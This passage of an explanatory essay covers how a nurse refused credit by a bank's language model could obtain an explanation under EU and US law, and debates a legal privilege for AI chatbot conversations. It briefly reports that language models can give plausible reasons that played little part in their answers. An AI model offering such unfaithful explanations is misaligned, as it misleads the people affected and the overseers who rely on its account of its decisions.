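The bank can hold all five, and it needs most of them to meet its own obligations. But the model's explanation may not state the real reason for the grade, because language models can give plausible reasons that played little part in their answers. If the explanation mentions irregular income, the bank can rerun her application with the same total income paid regularly. If she then gets a B in nine runs out of ten, irregular income probably mattered.

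That test needs the same model version, which the provider may have retired. The provider can help her more by keeping old versions available than by keeping her transcript, and doing so requires no user data. Legal 500 notes that the amended AI Act requires written agreements with suppliers of AI models, so the bank could ask for access to old versions in its agreement.

She has several possible routes to an explanation, and they lead mainly to the bank:

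- The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's top court decided that this means an understandable account of how a company used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.
- The EU's new consumer credit rules, due to apply from November 2026, let her ask the lender to explain an automated credit assessment and have a person review it.
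- The AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation using a high-risk system, where other EU law doesn't already give one. The amendments did not change dates they did not specifically address, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and this right is outside the postponed sections. But the article that defines high-risk systems is inside them, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

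If the bank instead buys a finished credit score from another company, that company may owe the nurse an explanation and need records of its own. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

In the United States, the lender must also give the applicant specific reasons for a refusal and generally keep the application records for 25 months.

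This arrangement is weak because the bank holds the evidence against itself. If the bank has lost the records, it may have broken the law, but the nurse still has no answer. If it has altered them, she may never know, unless the provider kept a cryptographic commitment to each exchange.

### A legal privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman wants the law to protect some AI conversations that providers hold. He told reporters in 2025 that people share their most sensitive medical problems with ChatGPT and should have the same protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. Axios reported his estimate that OpenAI received only "double digits" of law-enforcement requests a year, though the number was growing.

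The best argument for this "AI privilege" is that people need to speak frankly to get good advice, and many can't afford a lawyer. Barczentewicz, a legal scholar, adds that technical protection may not last without legal protection, because a court could order a provider to build the access it lacks. He also thinks sealed services strengthen the case for the privilege, since users will confide more in them and reasonably expect confidentiality.

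Existing legal privilege is a poor fit for chatbot conversations. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude and later shared with his lawyers, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy did not promise confidentiality. Unlike lawyers and doctors, a chatbot company has no licence to lose and no duty to put the client first. Barczentewicz expects personalised advertising to make the comparison with those professions harder to defend.

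A privilege would also keep evidence from people with good claims. The New York Times might never have seen the 20 million chats, and families suing over ChatGPT's role in a death could struggle to see its replies to the user. OpenAI would gain from keeping its logs out of court, and could still read them unless the law also restricted that.

Some of these objections have answers. A privilege normally belongs to the client, so a user suing OpenAI could waive it, and lawmakers could copy the usual exception for people who seek help with a crime. With those limits, a narrow privilege for medical and legal advice seems reasonable, but protecting every conversation would hide too much. Even a narrow privilege would be awkward to apply to a sample like the one in the Times case, because a person or a program would have to read all 20 million chats to find the privileged ones.
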